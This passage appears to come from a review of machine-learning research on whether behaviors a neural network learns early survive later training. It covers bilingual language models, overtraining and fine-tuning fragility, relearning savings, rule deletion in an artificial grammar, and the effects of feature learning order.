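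Loss of plasticity would still make it harder for a developer to remove a habit, because the model would learn the replacement more slowly. But it should slow the removal of early and late habits equally. To test whether early habits are harder to remove, an experimenter could teach a network two equally strong habits at different times, then try to train each one away, starting from the same checkpoint.

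Restoring plasticity would not by itself remove either habit. Shrink and perturb largely preserves a network's answers, and continual backpropagation replaces only the least-used units. A habit that helps with most tasks would probably depend on heavily used units, which continual backpropagation does not replace.

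## The case that later training overwrites what came first

A network that learns new things easily may also lose old ones easily. Some researchers think this is normal for neural networks, and that new data replace what a network learned first unless someone protects it. Much of their evidence comes from language learning, because people seem to have a critical period for it. Children who move abroad usually come to speak the new language like natives, and adults usually don't. Age also protects the first language. Adults who emigrate rarely lose theirs, but a group of Korean children adopted by French families could no longer recognize Korean when tested later, although some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.

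Some scholars attribute both effects to a brain that matures on a fixed timetable. Others think learning itself causes them, and have drawn an argument from early neural networks. Units in those networks typically had outputs between 0 and 1, and a unit with output a learned at a rate proportional to a(1 − a). Most outputs started near 0.5, where this product is 0.25, but training moved many of them close to 0 or 1. At 0.99 the product is about 0.01, so the unit learned roughly 25 times more slowly from an error of the same size. On this account, a network that learns its first language well should have trouble learning a second.

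### Two languages on five schedules

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested this prediction on the language models GPT-2 (137 million weights) and RoBERTa (125 million weights). The first language was German or Finnish, and the second was English. The models normally made six passes through about 600 million tokens of each language. The table shows the five schedules, with German as the first language.

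| Schedule | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | English | Other English text |
| Interleaved | German and English, alternating | The same |
| Sequential | German | English |
| Sequential-interleaved | German | German and English, alternating |
| Sequential with protection | German | English, with a penalty for changing weights that matter for German |

The interleaved and sequential schedules gave a model the same amount of each language and differed only in timing. Models that switched from German or Finnish to English did at least as well in English as models that had alternated from the start, and often slightly better. With 48 passes through each language instead of six, the two schedules gave almost the same result. The comparison slightly favors the models that started English late, because they had just spent half their training on English alone and no longer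 had to be good at their first language. The monolingual models did best, but they had seen twice as much English.

Another of their experiments comes closer to the comparison that shows entrenchment. They trained GPT-2 models first on one of ten human languages or on the programming language Java, then trained them all on the same 100 million tokens of English. The models' scores on a grammar test showed no clear pattern, and the model that started with Java scored higher than most of those that started with a human language. But models whose first language was less closely related to English predicted English text slightly worse, as measured by perplexity per character, which is roughly the number of equally likely characters the model is choosing among. Their perplexity was mostly 0.1 to 0.3 higher than a monolingual model's, on a total of about 2.4, and part of that gap reflects the monolingual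 model's extra training on English. The researchers call the effect small, but it compounds across characters, so a rise from 2.3 to 2.4 per character raises the perplexity of a five-letter word by about 24%.

To see what happens to a first language, the researchers reversed the order and trained the models on English first, which let them keep using their English tests. The models rapidly lost almost everything they had learned of English once the English text stopped. Alternating English with the second language prevented the loss completely. When German and Finnish were the first languages, they still deteriorated substantially even after much longer early training of 48 passes.

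### Protecting the first language

The fifth schedule used elastic weight consolidation, the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues devised to reduce forgetting. It adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i at the end of the first task, F_i is its Fisher information, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for the weights that mattered most for the first task.

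Suppose that training on English alone would move a weight from 0 to 1, and that the English loss has curvature h around 1. With the penalty, the weight settles at h/(h + λF). If λF is nine times h, the weight moves only a tenth of the way, however long training continues. Similarly, even with 48 passes, the protected bilingual models' English did not improve past a level that depended on λ.

With this penalty, the models showed both human effects. They kept much of their first language and learned the second much less well. Constantinescu and colleagues chose λ so that a model was about equally good at both languages. Fully preserving the first language would have raised the prediction error on the second by about 1.5 nats, which cuts the probability of a typical correct token by more than three quarters. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiments on handwritten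 digits and found a milder version of the same trade-off.

The effects appeared only with the penalty because ordinary training on English does nothing to preserve German. Once the German text stops, errors in German no longer contribute to the loss, and gradient descent changes any weight if doing so improves English. The researchers switched the penalty on when the first language ended, to imitate a brain that matures at a set age, so the early learning lasted because of their intervention.

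### Which claims this refutes

Constantinescu and colleagues distinguish two strong claims about critical periods. One is that every successful statistical learner will develop a critical period simply by learning. Their models refute this claim if they count as successful learners. The models chose the grammatical sentence about 75% of the time on a test where people agree with the answer key 89% of the time.

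The other claim is that critical periods require an inborn mechanism. The experiments are consistent with it but support it only weakly, because other learners, possibly including people, might develop a critical period from experience alone. The results also do not contradict the evidence that blurred pictures can do lasting harm to an image classifier, because a critical period can occur in some cases even if it is avoidable.

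The learning rate complicates this result too. Each model started its second language with a new optimizer and a restored learning rate, as is usual in fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the models artificially easy to change. The same treatment nearly eliminated the critical period in Pawlak's image classifiers, so it may have removed a critical period in these models before anyone could observe it.

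### Speech models trained on talk to children

The human critical period for language is especially obvious in pronunciation, which text models cannot capture. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, therefore trained HuBERT, a model that learns from recordings without transcripts. It learns by predicting labels for hidden stretches of audio, and the labels come from an earlier round of its own training. The recordings were of parents talking to young children at home, with 106.5 hours of each language for the English and Japanese pair and 81.6 hours of each for the English and French pair.

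Koga and colleagues saved ten copies of the model at points between 5,000 and 120,000 steps of training on the first language, then trained each copy for 120,000 steps on the second. To test a model's English, they gave it three short clips, such as "dig", "dog" and another speaker's "dig", and checked whether its representation of the third clip was closer to its representation of the matching word.

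Accuracy in the second language generally stayed level or improved with more training on the first, whereas a human-like critical period would have made the latest starters the worst. The pattern for the first language was also the reverse of the human one. Models that had trained longest on English tended to lose the most when English training stopped, and those that had trained on it only briefly got better at English while learning Japanese or French. However, a model that stops English training after 5,000 steps has little English to lose and still has much to learn about speech in general. Mixing English into the second stage largely prevented the loss.

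No model that trained first on Japanese or French became as good at English as a model that trained only on English, although both had 120,000 steps of English training. This suggests that the first language had a lasting effect, but the shortfall may have come from the labels for the English recordings and not from anything that persisted in the weights. Those labels came from the copy of the model that had trained on the other language. A barely trained copy produces poor labels, which would explain why the shortfall was largest when the first stage was short.

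### More pretraining, more forgetting

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a language model with more pretraining can lose more of its abilities when developers fine-tune it. If practice made early learning more secure, we would expect the model to keep more of them. The team studied OLMo-1B, a one-billion-weight model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They fine-tuned several checkpoints to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

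Springer and colleagues found that more pretraining always gave a better model before fine-tuning, but not after. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. It did only about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

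Models with seven billion weights did not show this decline in tests up to about 3 trillion tokens. That may be because larger models need more data to reach the same point. OLMo-1B began to decline after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight. If the decline depends on this ratio, a model with seven billion weights would not begin to decline until about 17.5 trillion tokens.

The published checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more pretraining a model had received, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning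 rate also did more damage to models with more pretraining. The researchers call this pattern progressive sensitivity. Extra pretraining improves the model but also increases the damage from later changes, and past a certain point the added damage exceeds the improvement.

Springer and colleagues showed how this can arise in a two-layer linear network. Learning a mode of strength s removes s² from the error. But the mode's weights also amplify any noise in the weights they multiply. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, noise of variance γ² then adds 2dγ²s to the error, so learning the mode changes the error after noise by

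2dγ²s − s²

With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, learning a mode of strength 10 lowers the disturbed network's error by 80, but learning a mode of strength 1 raises it by 1. Any mode weaker than 2 raises the error. Because the network learns weak modes last, a long enough run eventually adds only modes that make the disturbed network worse.

Longer early training can therefore make a model's abilities more fragile, but the earliest ones are not necessarily the most fragile. In this example, the network learned the strong mode first, and the noise destroys only a fifth of what that mode contributed, while it adds twice as much error as the weak mode removed. The experiments with language models measured overall performance, so they do not show whether abilities learned early in pretraining survive better than those learned late.

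*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides some independent support for the finding. It reports that longer pretraining can make language models less stable during fine-tuning, although small vision models became more stable.

### Training length or learning rate?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute this fragility to the falling learning rate rather than the number of tokens. As in Kim and Lee's linear networks, the model can settle in sharper regions of the loss surface as developers lower the rate, and the same change to the weights does more damage there.

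SmolLM3-3B, a model with three billion weights, is a useful test because its learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell only near the end. Fine-tuning disturbed the representations of the earlier checkpoints by about the same amount, however long they had trained. Both the disturbance and forgetting rose sharply once the rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. The models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves all ended at a learning rate of zero, yet those with more pretraining were more sensitive. But longer runs spend more steps at low rates, which might reconcile the two accounts.

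How much a model forgets also depends heavily on how its developers carry out the later training, including the learning rate they choose. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each at several learning rates, and compared them at points where they fitted the new data equally well. Lower rates preserved more of the models' general abilities. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues reduced the damage from overtraining by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data or by moving gradually from one to the other.

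### How far overwriting goes

Those who believe that early learning lasts can reply that these experiments favored overwriting. In the bilingual study, the second stage was as long as the first, contained none of the first language and began at a restored learning rate. Fine-tuning OLMo-1B used far less data than pretraining it, but the switch was just as abrupt. The studies also measured the models' performance, and Zhou's relearning experiment showed that a model with poor recall can still retain traces of earlier learning.

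In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) used conditions less favorable to overwriting. They first trained models with 100 million to a billion weights on either English or another material (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). They then trained all the models on three parts English to one part of the other material. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up. At every size, models that had started with the other material ended up worse at predicting English than those that had started with English.

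In this apparent case of entrenchment, the models that started with English had also seen more of it. The largest ones trained for 43,000 steps in each stage, which gave them 75,250 steps of English if they started with it and 32,250 if they didn't. Since these models saw only about 1.4 bytes of text per weight in all, the extra English alone might explain the gap.

Their experiments with small image classifiers are more informative, because the second stage was four times as long as the first and continued until accuracy leveled off. Some networks first learned arbitrary labels for the pictures, and then all of them trained mostly on correct ones. Narrow networks that had started with arbitrary labels ended up less accurate, even though they had largely forgotten those labels. In wide networks the difference almost disappeared. Early training can therefore reduce a network's final accuracy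 even when the behavior it taught is mostly lost. The order of training can also affect what survives. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that mixing post-training data into pretraining helped models retain what they learned from that data through later fine-tuning.

Overwriting is still the best explanation of how behavior changes when the training data change. The models lost German even after 48 passes, so long practice had not fixed the behavior in place. Nor had learning German used up their ability to learn, since they did not struggle with English. Hidden traces may speed up relearning, but whether a model can still handle German depends mainly on whether its recent training included any. The same evidence limits the overwriting position, because even a first language with little protection survived when it stayed in the training data.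 Forgetting therefore gives developers no reason to expect a habit to fade if later training keeps exercising it.

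## The case that behavior changes while its foundations stay

A model that can no longer use German may still contain structures it built while learning German. Supporters of the fourth position expect the structures that later learning depends on to become entrenched. A speech model, for example, may detect pitches and sudden onsets in a recording, use these to tell speech sounds apart, and use the sounds to recognize words. Relabeling a word affects little else, but changing how the model detects onsets disturbs everything it computes from them. Supporters argue that training therefore tends to keep the old detectors and adjust the later stages that use them.

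Studies of adopted children also suggest that early learning can persist when behavior no longer shows it. The Korean adoptees in France could not recognize their first language, but brain scans of Chinese children who grew up speaking French after adoption showed responses to Mandarin that resembled those of Mandarin speakers. Korean adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands learned to distinguish Korean sounds faster than people who had never known the language, though the Swedish group had no such advantage in grammar. Because the adoptees' brains had also matured, the studies can't show whether learning alone would leave such traces.

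### A speech model that changes language

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, used neural networks to study the problem without maturation. They trained speech-recognition models with 109 million weights on English, French and German, with about 1,000 hours of recordings in each language. Each model had a 12-layer encoder, which turned sound into representations, and a decoder, which turned these into text. A model trained on one language for 8,400 updates, enough for basic competence, and then switched abruptly to another.

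The learning rate rose during the first 12,000 updates and stayed constant after that. The models therefore learned most of their second language in larger steps than their first, which should have helped the second language overwrite the first.

In the main example, a model trained first on German and then on French. To test its German, the researchers connected its encoder to a decoder from a German model. Within 4,000 updates of French, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% that the decoder scored on scrambled input. French accuracy eventually reached 93.6%, against 93.7% for models trained only on French, even though the switched model had received 8,400 fewer French updates. The encoder may still have held some information about German in a form that the German decoder couldn't use.

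The researchers then looked for traces of German inside the encoder. They played 500 German recordings to several models and calculated, layer by layer, which pairs of recordings produced similar activity. Two models that group the recordings in the same way organize sound similarly, even if their weights differ. On a similarity scale where models trained on different languages score 0% and models trained on the same language score 100%, the first four layers of the switched model still scored 8.3% when compared with a German model. This trace stopped shrinking after about 15,000 training updates on French. The other eight layers kept almost no trace of German.

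A control model that had switched from English to French also resembled German models, at 6.3%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. English and German are related, so much of the trace probably consists of features that serve both. A second test distinguished the two training histories better. The researchers froze each model and trained a simple classifier on every layer to identify speech sounds from the lost language. Across six pairs of languages, models once trained on the lost language did better than the controls in layers 1 to 8, but not in layers 9 to 12. By this measure, the trace reached somewhat higher layers than the comparison of recordings had suggested.

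More early training did not always leave a larger trace. The trace nearly doubled, from about 4% to 8%, when the first stage grew from 3,400 to 5,000 updates. It peaked between 5,000 and 6,700 and had begun to decline by 8,400, though in one of the four pairs tested, English to French, it kept growing. The learning rate was still rising throughout this range, so models with a longer first stage had also taken larger steps, and exposure alone may not explain the peak. Koga and colleagues had found something comparable in behavior, where the models that trained longest on English tended to lose the most of it.

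### Relearning the lost language

When the researchers retrained the German-to-French model on German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than a model trained only on French and 12.8% fewer than the English-to-French control. These figures imply that early training on English reduced the updates the control needed by less than 2% relative to the French-only model. In the comparison of recordings, English had left nearly as large a trace as German, but it barely helped the control learn German, so the size of a trace is a poor guide to its usefulness.

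Plantinga and colleagues swapped blocks of four layers between the German-to-French model and a French-only one to find out which layers held the advantage. They let each hybrid adjust briefly to its new layers, then trained it on German. Swapping layers 1 to 4 reduced the advantage the most. The researchers say in one place that the advantage disappeared and in another that a significant fraction of it did.

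If the advantage disappeared completely, leaving the two models tied, that would suggest that the exchanged low layers contributed about as much to it as the rest of the network, unless the exchange itself damaged what they held. If the low layers had held the whole advantage, the French-only model should have gained it when it received them, and the other model should have fallen behind.

These experiments meet the test for entrenchment, because models with the same French training differed according to what they had learned before. But they do not show that the German features persisted despite pressure from French training to remove them. Many features useful for German may also be useful for French, in which case French training would not have created that pressure.

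### Savings in other networks

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described savings in 1885, and researchers applied the idea to neural networks soon after discovering catastrophic forgetting. In Zhou's experiment with invented facts, a new fact took only about four updates to learn, so the 18% saving was about 0.7 of an update. The advantage was greatest after two updates and had almost disappeared by 16. This advantage stayed about the same size while later training weakened recall and then let it partly recover, so a model's recall of a fact may be a poor predictor of how fast it will relearn that fact.

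Savings can also build up with repetition. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network learned ten tasks one after another and retrained on the earlier ones each time it added a new one. Each addition caused less forgetting of the first task, until there was almost none. The retraining needed to restore a task fell roughly as a power of the number of times the network had trained on it.

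In the same experiment, learning the second task badly disrupted the first, and knowing the first slowed learning of the second. From the third task on, earlier learning helped more and more. This is a reason for caution about most experiments on early learning, because they stop after the second stage, where this network's behavior was least typical.

### Deleting rules from an artificial grammar

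It is hard to tell when a German speech model has lost all the features it should contain, because nobody knows exactly what they are. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing a language with a known grammar.

The grammar builds every sentence from a single symbol, one of 24. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, other rules replace each of those with a pair, and four rounds of this produce 16 tokens. Each symbol has six alternative pairs, which act as synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so a reader who knows the rules can reconstruct the whole tree of replacements from the tokens. The grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵ sentences, about 11 trillion, far more than a network could memorize.

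The researchers trained a small language model on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six alternatives for every symbol at every level and continued training on sentences that used only the remaining rules. The loss had no special penalty for using the deleted rules.

They measured behavior by having the model write sentences and counting how often it used a deleted rule, which at first was half the time. They measured representations by replacing one pair in a sentence with a deleted synonym and comparing the model's internal activity before and after. The similarity is close to 1 if the model still treats the two as synonyms. They also checked whether the model could predict a permitted ending from a beginning that used deleted rules.

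The model soon stopped using the deleted rules almost entirely, but it still treated them as synonyms of the permitted ones. Given half a sentence in which about half the rules were deleted ones, it usually completed the sentence correctly with permitted rules. The representations began to change only after orders of magnitude more training. The model then gradually stopped treating deleted and permitted pairs as synonyms, and its predictions after deleted rules got worse.

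### Two timescales

Luo and colleagues explain the delay by the difference between a steady push and random noise. With Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If every step goes in the same direction, the weight travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the direction varies at random, most steps cancel out and the distance grows only as η√t. Moving a weight by a distance d therefore takes about

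d/η steps under a steady push

(d/η)² steps under random noise

At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight needs 100 steps to move 0.01 if every update moves it in the same direction, and 10,000 steps if the updates are random noise. At a tenth of that learning rate, it needs 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps, respectively.

The researchers fine-tuned at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, and the measurements fit both formulas. The time until the model stopped using deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the representations changed was inversely proportional to its square. Lowering the learning rate therefore widens the gap between the two times. This may partly explain why fine-tuning at low rates preserved more of the general abilities of Rofin and colleagues' models.

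In another test, the researchers changed the loss so that it no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The model's use of deleted rules leveled off at a low value instead of continuing to fall. The representations still decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

Weight decay can shorten the delay. It takes effect over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η at 0.0001 and λ at 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than the noise would have needed to erase the representations, they disappeared sooner. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values made the representations last longer, and a strong enough pull preserved them for the whole run. Neither treatment changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules, since that required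 only small changes to the weights.

The researchers restored the full grammar at different points and measured how long the model took to use the deleted rules again. While the representations were intact, it relearned the upper three levels much faster than a new network could learn them. After the representations had decayed, only the top level was still faster to relearn. The lowest rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch no matter when the grammar was restored, because the model first had to undo their suppression. Prior learning can therefore slow later learning, although this test used only one network.

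### A bilingual model loses French

A model trained on real text showed the same two stages, but much closer together. Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 34 million weights on documents that mixed English and French sentences, and then trained it only on English. It had almost stopped writing French long before step 100. Until about step 100, it could still distinguish a normal French sentence from one with its words shuffled, and it could use French context to predict English. Both abilities then declined. Bilingual models later trained only on French or only on Turkish lost their English in a similar sequence, and an English-Turkish model trained only on English lost its Turkish.

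Up to step 100, the model recovered its French almost immediately when French text returned. By step 1,000, it needed nearly as much training as a model that had never seen French. The foundations therefore survived only briefly in this experiment. The same pattern appeared without weight decay, but the researchers used only one fine-tuning rate for the bilingual models, so it is not clear that noise was the cause. They also fine-tuned two larger models to write code in a single format and found a similar delay only in some cases.

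By contrast, Plantinga and colleagues' speech models kept their traces through more than 15,000 updates. The two results concern different abilities. Recognizing a coherent French sentence depends on vocabulary and grammar, which English training does not exercise. The speech traces were in layers that process basic features of sound, and French and German share many of these features.

### First learned, first suppressed

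In the artificial grammar, the rules the model learned first were also the first to disappear from its behavior. It first learned the lowest rules, which decide which tokens stand side by side, and later learned the top rule, which joins the two halves of a sentence. When the researchers deleted half the rules, the model stopped using the lowest ones first and the top one last.

The table compares the times under the formulas that Luo and colleagues found to fit their measurements, with the lowest level set to 1 in each column.

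| Level of the rules | Data needed to learn them | Time for the model to stop using deleted ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighboring tokens) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 36 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 216 | 3 |
| 4 (the two halves of the sentence) | 1,296 | 5.2 |

Learning takes over a thousand times as much data at the top level as at the bottom, but suppression takes only about five times as long. Luo and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning reuses representations that pretraining had to build. The representations at the three levels tested began to decay at similar times, rather than in the order of learning or suppression.

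Signal strength could explain why learning and suppression follow the same order. A token usually has about six possible right-hand neighbors within its pair, so seeing it narrows the choice a great deal. A token tells the model much less about a distant one, because many combinations of rules can connect them. The model learns the strong correlation between neighbors first. Deleting half the rules also changes the strong correlation most. Each of the six neighbors had a probability of about 1/6, and now three have 1/3 and three have 0. Further up, averaging over many combinations of rules makes the change in any token's probability smaller. In the researchers' approximation, its size at level ℓ is proportional to

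1/√(kˡ)

where k is the number of alternatives that remain for each symbol and the exponent l is the level ℓ. A larger change produces a stronger gradient, so the model adjusts sooner.

This account is incomplete. It assumes that the representations stay fixed and that the first step of fine-tuning predicts later steps. A linear approximation of the network matched the real network's timing only at the lowest level, and the researchers regard the agreement at higher levels as an open problem.

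The growth law for deep linear networks leads to a similar result. Suppose a mode has reached strength K, and later data contain the same inputs but no longer call for the response. The target s is then 0, and the law becomes

dK/dt = −2K²/τ

A mode of initial strength K loses half its strength in a time of τ/(2K). A mode of strength 10, which the network learned early, takes 0.05τ, while a mode of strength 2, which it learned later, takes 0.25τ. The early mode weakens faster but never drops below the late one. After 0.25τ, their strengths are 1.67 and 1. The early mode has therefore lasted better if an experimenter measures the strength that remains, but the late mode has lasted better if the measure is the share of initial strength that remains.

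Results from image classifiers seem to support the opposite conclusion. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, trained ten networks on half the classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the other half. They measured how early the networks learned each picture by the share of epochs in which a network classified it correctly. The pictures learned early were the ones the networks still recognized at the end. The correlation was 0.995, although the researchers calculated it from averages over groups of pictures, which hides much of the variation. The pattern remained when they mixed some of the old pictures into the second round of training.

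The two experiments differ in what the later data contained. In the classifiers' second stage, the old pictures never came back with different labels, so any forgetting was a side effect of learning something else. In the grammar experiment, the same symbols kept appearing with a changed set of continuations, so training acted directly on what the model had learned. A strong early pattern may hold up well while a network learns something else, yet change quickly when new data contradict it. Simplicity may also explain the classifiers' result, since Hacohen and Tuytelaars note that the pictures learned early tend to be the simple ones.

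### Layers of a network and levels of a grammar

Traces lasted longest in the lowest layers of the speech models, while the lowest rules of the grammar were suppressed first. These results do not conflict, because the levels of the grammar are parts of the data rather than layers of the network. Luo and colleagues did not establish that the network handles the lowest rules in its lowest layers. They also found that the model stopped using those rules long before it lost the ability to interpret them, so the early suppression affected its output.

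The findings on how representations decay are harder to reconcile. In the grammar, the decay reached every tested level at about the same time, whereas in the speech models the low layers kept a trace that the higher ones lost. Noise moves all the weights, but training corrects those that the current task still uses. Later training would therefore maintain a feature of German sound that also helps with French, but not a deleted grammar rule. This may explain why the speech traces lasted. Training a speech model next on a language with very different sounds would be a good test.

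Experiments on image classifiers give some support for looking for these foundations in the low layers. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* found that freezing a network's lowest layers while it learned a second task hardly reduced its accuracy on that task. After the network had learned the second task, returning its highest layers to their earlier values restored much of its accuracy on the first, which suggests that the low layers were still good enough for both.

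But later layers can be stable too. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found in *The Tunnel Effect* that roughly the first seven layers of a 19-layer classifier accounted for most of the separation between classes, while the later ones mainly compressed the result. The later layers settled early in training, changed less than the first ones, and worked in much the same way when the task changed.

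### Does a foundation resist change?

If a structure is protected because much else depends on it, training should tend to leave it in place. In a relevant experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at only one level of the grammar with new random ones. When they replaced the top level, the model could still use everything it had learned about the levels below. When they replaced the bottom level, its predictions became little better than guessing, and it had to relearn all four levels in turn, which took the longest. The network did not keep the old rules even though replacing them required so much relearning, because gradient descent reduces the current error without accounting for how much will have to be relearned.

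*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* gives a theoretical reason why widely used features may be more vulnerable than specialized ones. In its simplified model, fine-tuning changes only features that vary in the new data. A specialized feature that never appears in that data receives no gradient and stays the same, but training overwrites broadly shared features because they do appear. Sharing can therefore preserve a feature if the new task needs it in the same form, or expose it to change if the new task needs something different.

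Foundations can also limit what later training achieves, even when they do not determine a model's current behavior. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about distances and other relations among 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. They then taught each model to calculate angles between cities in the same region, either the Americas or the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the models.

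The cause was the models' internal representations. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy a good model's representations, accuracy rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to copy its outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%.

In a further experiment, the pretraining data never related cities in one region to cities in the other, and the models formed two separate maps. Training on the missing relations afterwards did not join the maps. Accuracy on mixed questions stayed around 11%, and none of 25 runs did clearly better than the poor models. Copying in the representations of a model that had seen both regions together did raise accuracy.

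Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model that had to combine two separately learned facts. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 22% accuracy. Copying layer 10 from a better model raised this to 40%, while copying layer 2 added nothing beyond what the model gained from staying close to its own earlier representations. The useful remnants of earlier learning were near the output in this model, but mostly near the input in the speech model relearning German.

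## Is it being first that matters, or being simple, frequent or useful?

Features that a network learns early often last, but being learned first may not be the reason. A network tends to learn a pattern early because it is simple, common or useful, and any of these qualities could also make it last. For example, the pictures that Hacohen and Tuytelaars's classifiers still recognized at the end were simple as well as learned early. The reason matters to developers because teaching the model something else first should weaken a habit that lasts because it came first. Changing the order will achieve little if the habit lasts because it is useful, since later data will keep supporting it.

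In an early simulation, reported in *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, Smith, Cottrell and Anderson trained a small network to reproduce 200 random 20-bit patterns, all available from the start. The sooner the network learned a pattern, the smaller its final error on that pattern, with a correlation of 0.749 between learning time and final error. But the patterns it learned soonest also tended to resemble the others most, which could explain both the early learning and the low error. To isolate the effect of learning order, an experimenter has to teach the same things in the opposite order and keep everything else the same, including the total amount of practice.

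### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) reversed the order in this way in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a four-layer network to answer two questions about strings of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on. The hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on, which is hard because knowing three of the four gives no clue to the answer. After training, the network answered both questions perfectly on new strings.

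The researchers then measured how much of the activity in the last layer before the output depended on each feature. They found the best linear prediction, Wf(x), of the activity φ(x) from the feature's value f(x), and calculated

R² = 1 − E[‖Wf(x) − φ(x)‖²] / E[‖φ(x)‖²]

where E is an average over inputs and φ is measured from its mean. R² is the share of the variation in activity that the feature explains. When the network learned both features together, the easy one explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%, even though the network was equally accurate on both.

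Learning order was a likely explanation for the gap, because the network learned the easy feature almost at once. To test this, the researchers trained other networks on the hard feature until they had learned it, and only then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Teaching the easy feature first made almost no difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

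*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rest of the gap to the number of ways a network can compute a hard feature. For example, a network can detect that exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". These methods produce different patterns of activity, and a measure of only the final answer misses much of the intermediate work, which the easy feature doesn't need.

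To include that work, the 2024 study gave each combination of the hard feature's inputs its own label (16 labels for four inputs) and measured how much activity the labels explained together. The gap remained large in networks that had learned both features at once, but it disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, where the hard feature sometimes came out slightly ahead. By this measure, order matters a great deal. The measure inflates the hard feature's share, though, because it also counts activity that records the four inputs without combining them.

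Frequency also mattered: features that were on in 10% of the examples explained less of the variance in the activity than equally difficult features that were on in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features are learned earlier because they receive more updates, but part of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. A feature that is on in a fraction p of the examples and shifts the activity by a distance D contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance. That is 0.25D² for the common feature and 0.09D² for the rare one, so the rare one would explain only 36% as much even if both shifted the activity by the same distance.

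The feature learned first did not always end up dominant. When networks with shortcut connections classified pictures of single objects, shape took up more of their activity than color, although they had learned color first. Combining the Adam optimizer with moderate dropout also gave the hard feature a slight advantage by the end of training.

A feature's share of the network's activity can affect later learning. The researchers trained new classifiers on the network's representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. An early lead could grow this way, but the test does not show how much of the preference came from being learned first and how much from being simple. It also does not show that the easy feature would be harder to remove, because no later task made it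 misleading.

### Early words and late words

Psychologists had already faced the same problem with vocabulary. People recognize and say words they learned young faster than words they learned later, but the words children learn first are also common. Some researchers doubted that a neural network could show an advantage for early items, because new learning overwrites old. Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000, *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*) avoided the overwriting by continuing to train on early items while adding later ones, and the early items kept their advantage. Ellis and Lambon Ralph attributed this to falling plasticity, which left the network less able to tell the late items apart.

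Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, noticed that the items in these simulations had almost nothing in common. Each was an arbitrary string of bits, and the correct output was the same string with 10% of the bits changed at random, so learning one item did little to help with the next. English spelling is different, because someone who can read MIST already knows how to pronounce most of FIST.

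In one study, researchers trained a network to convert the spelling of 2,891 one-syllable words into sounds, and varied when it practiced 108 of them. In the first tenth of training, it saw each "early" word about 41 times and each "late" word about 4 times. By the last tenth, these numbers had reversed, and the totals per word over all of training were nearly equal, at 198 and 196. The researchers also swapped the two lists between runs, so that only timing differed between the groups. At the end of training, the average error was 0.50 for both groups.

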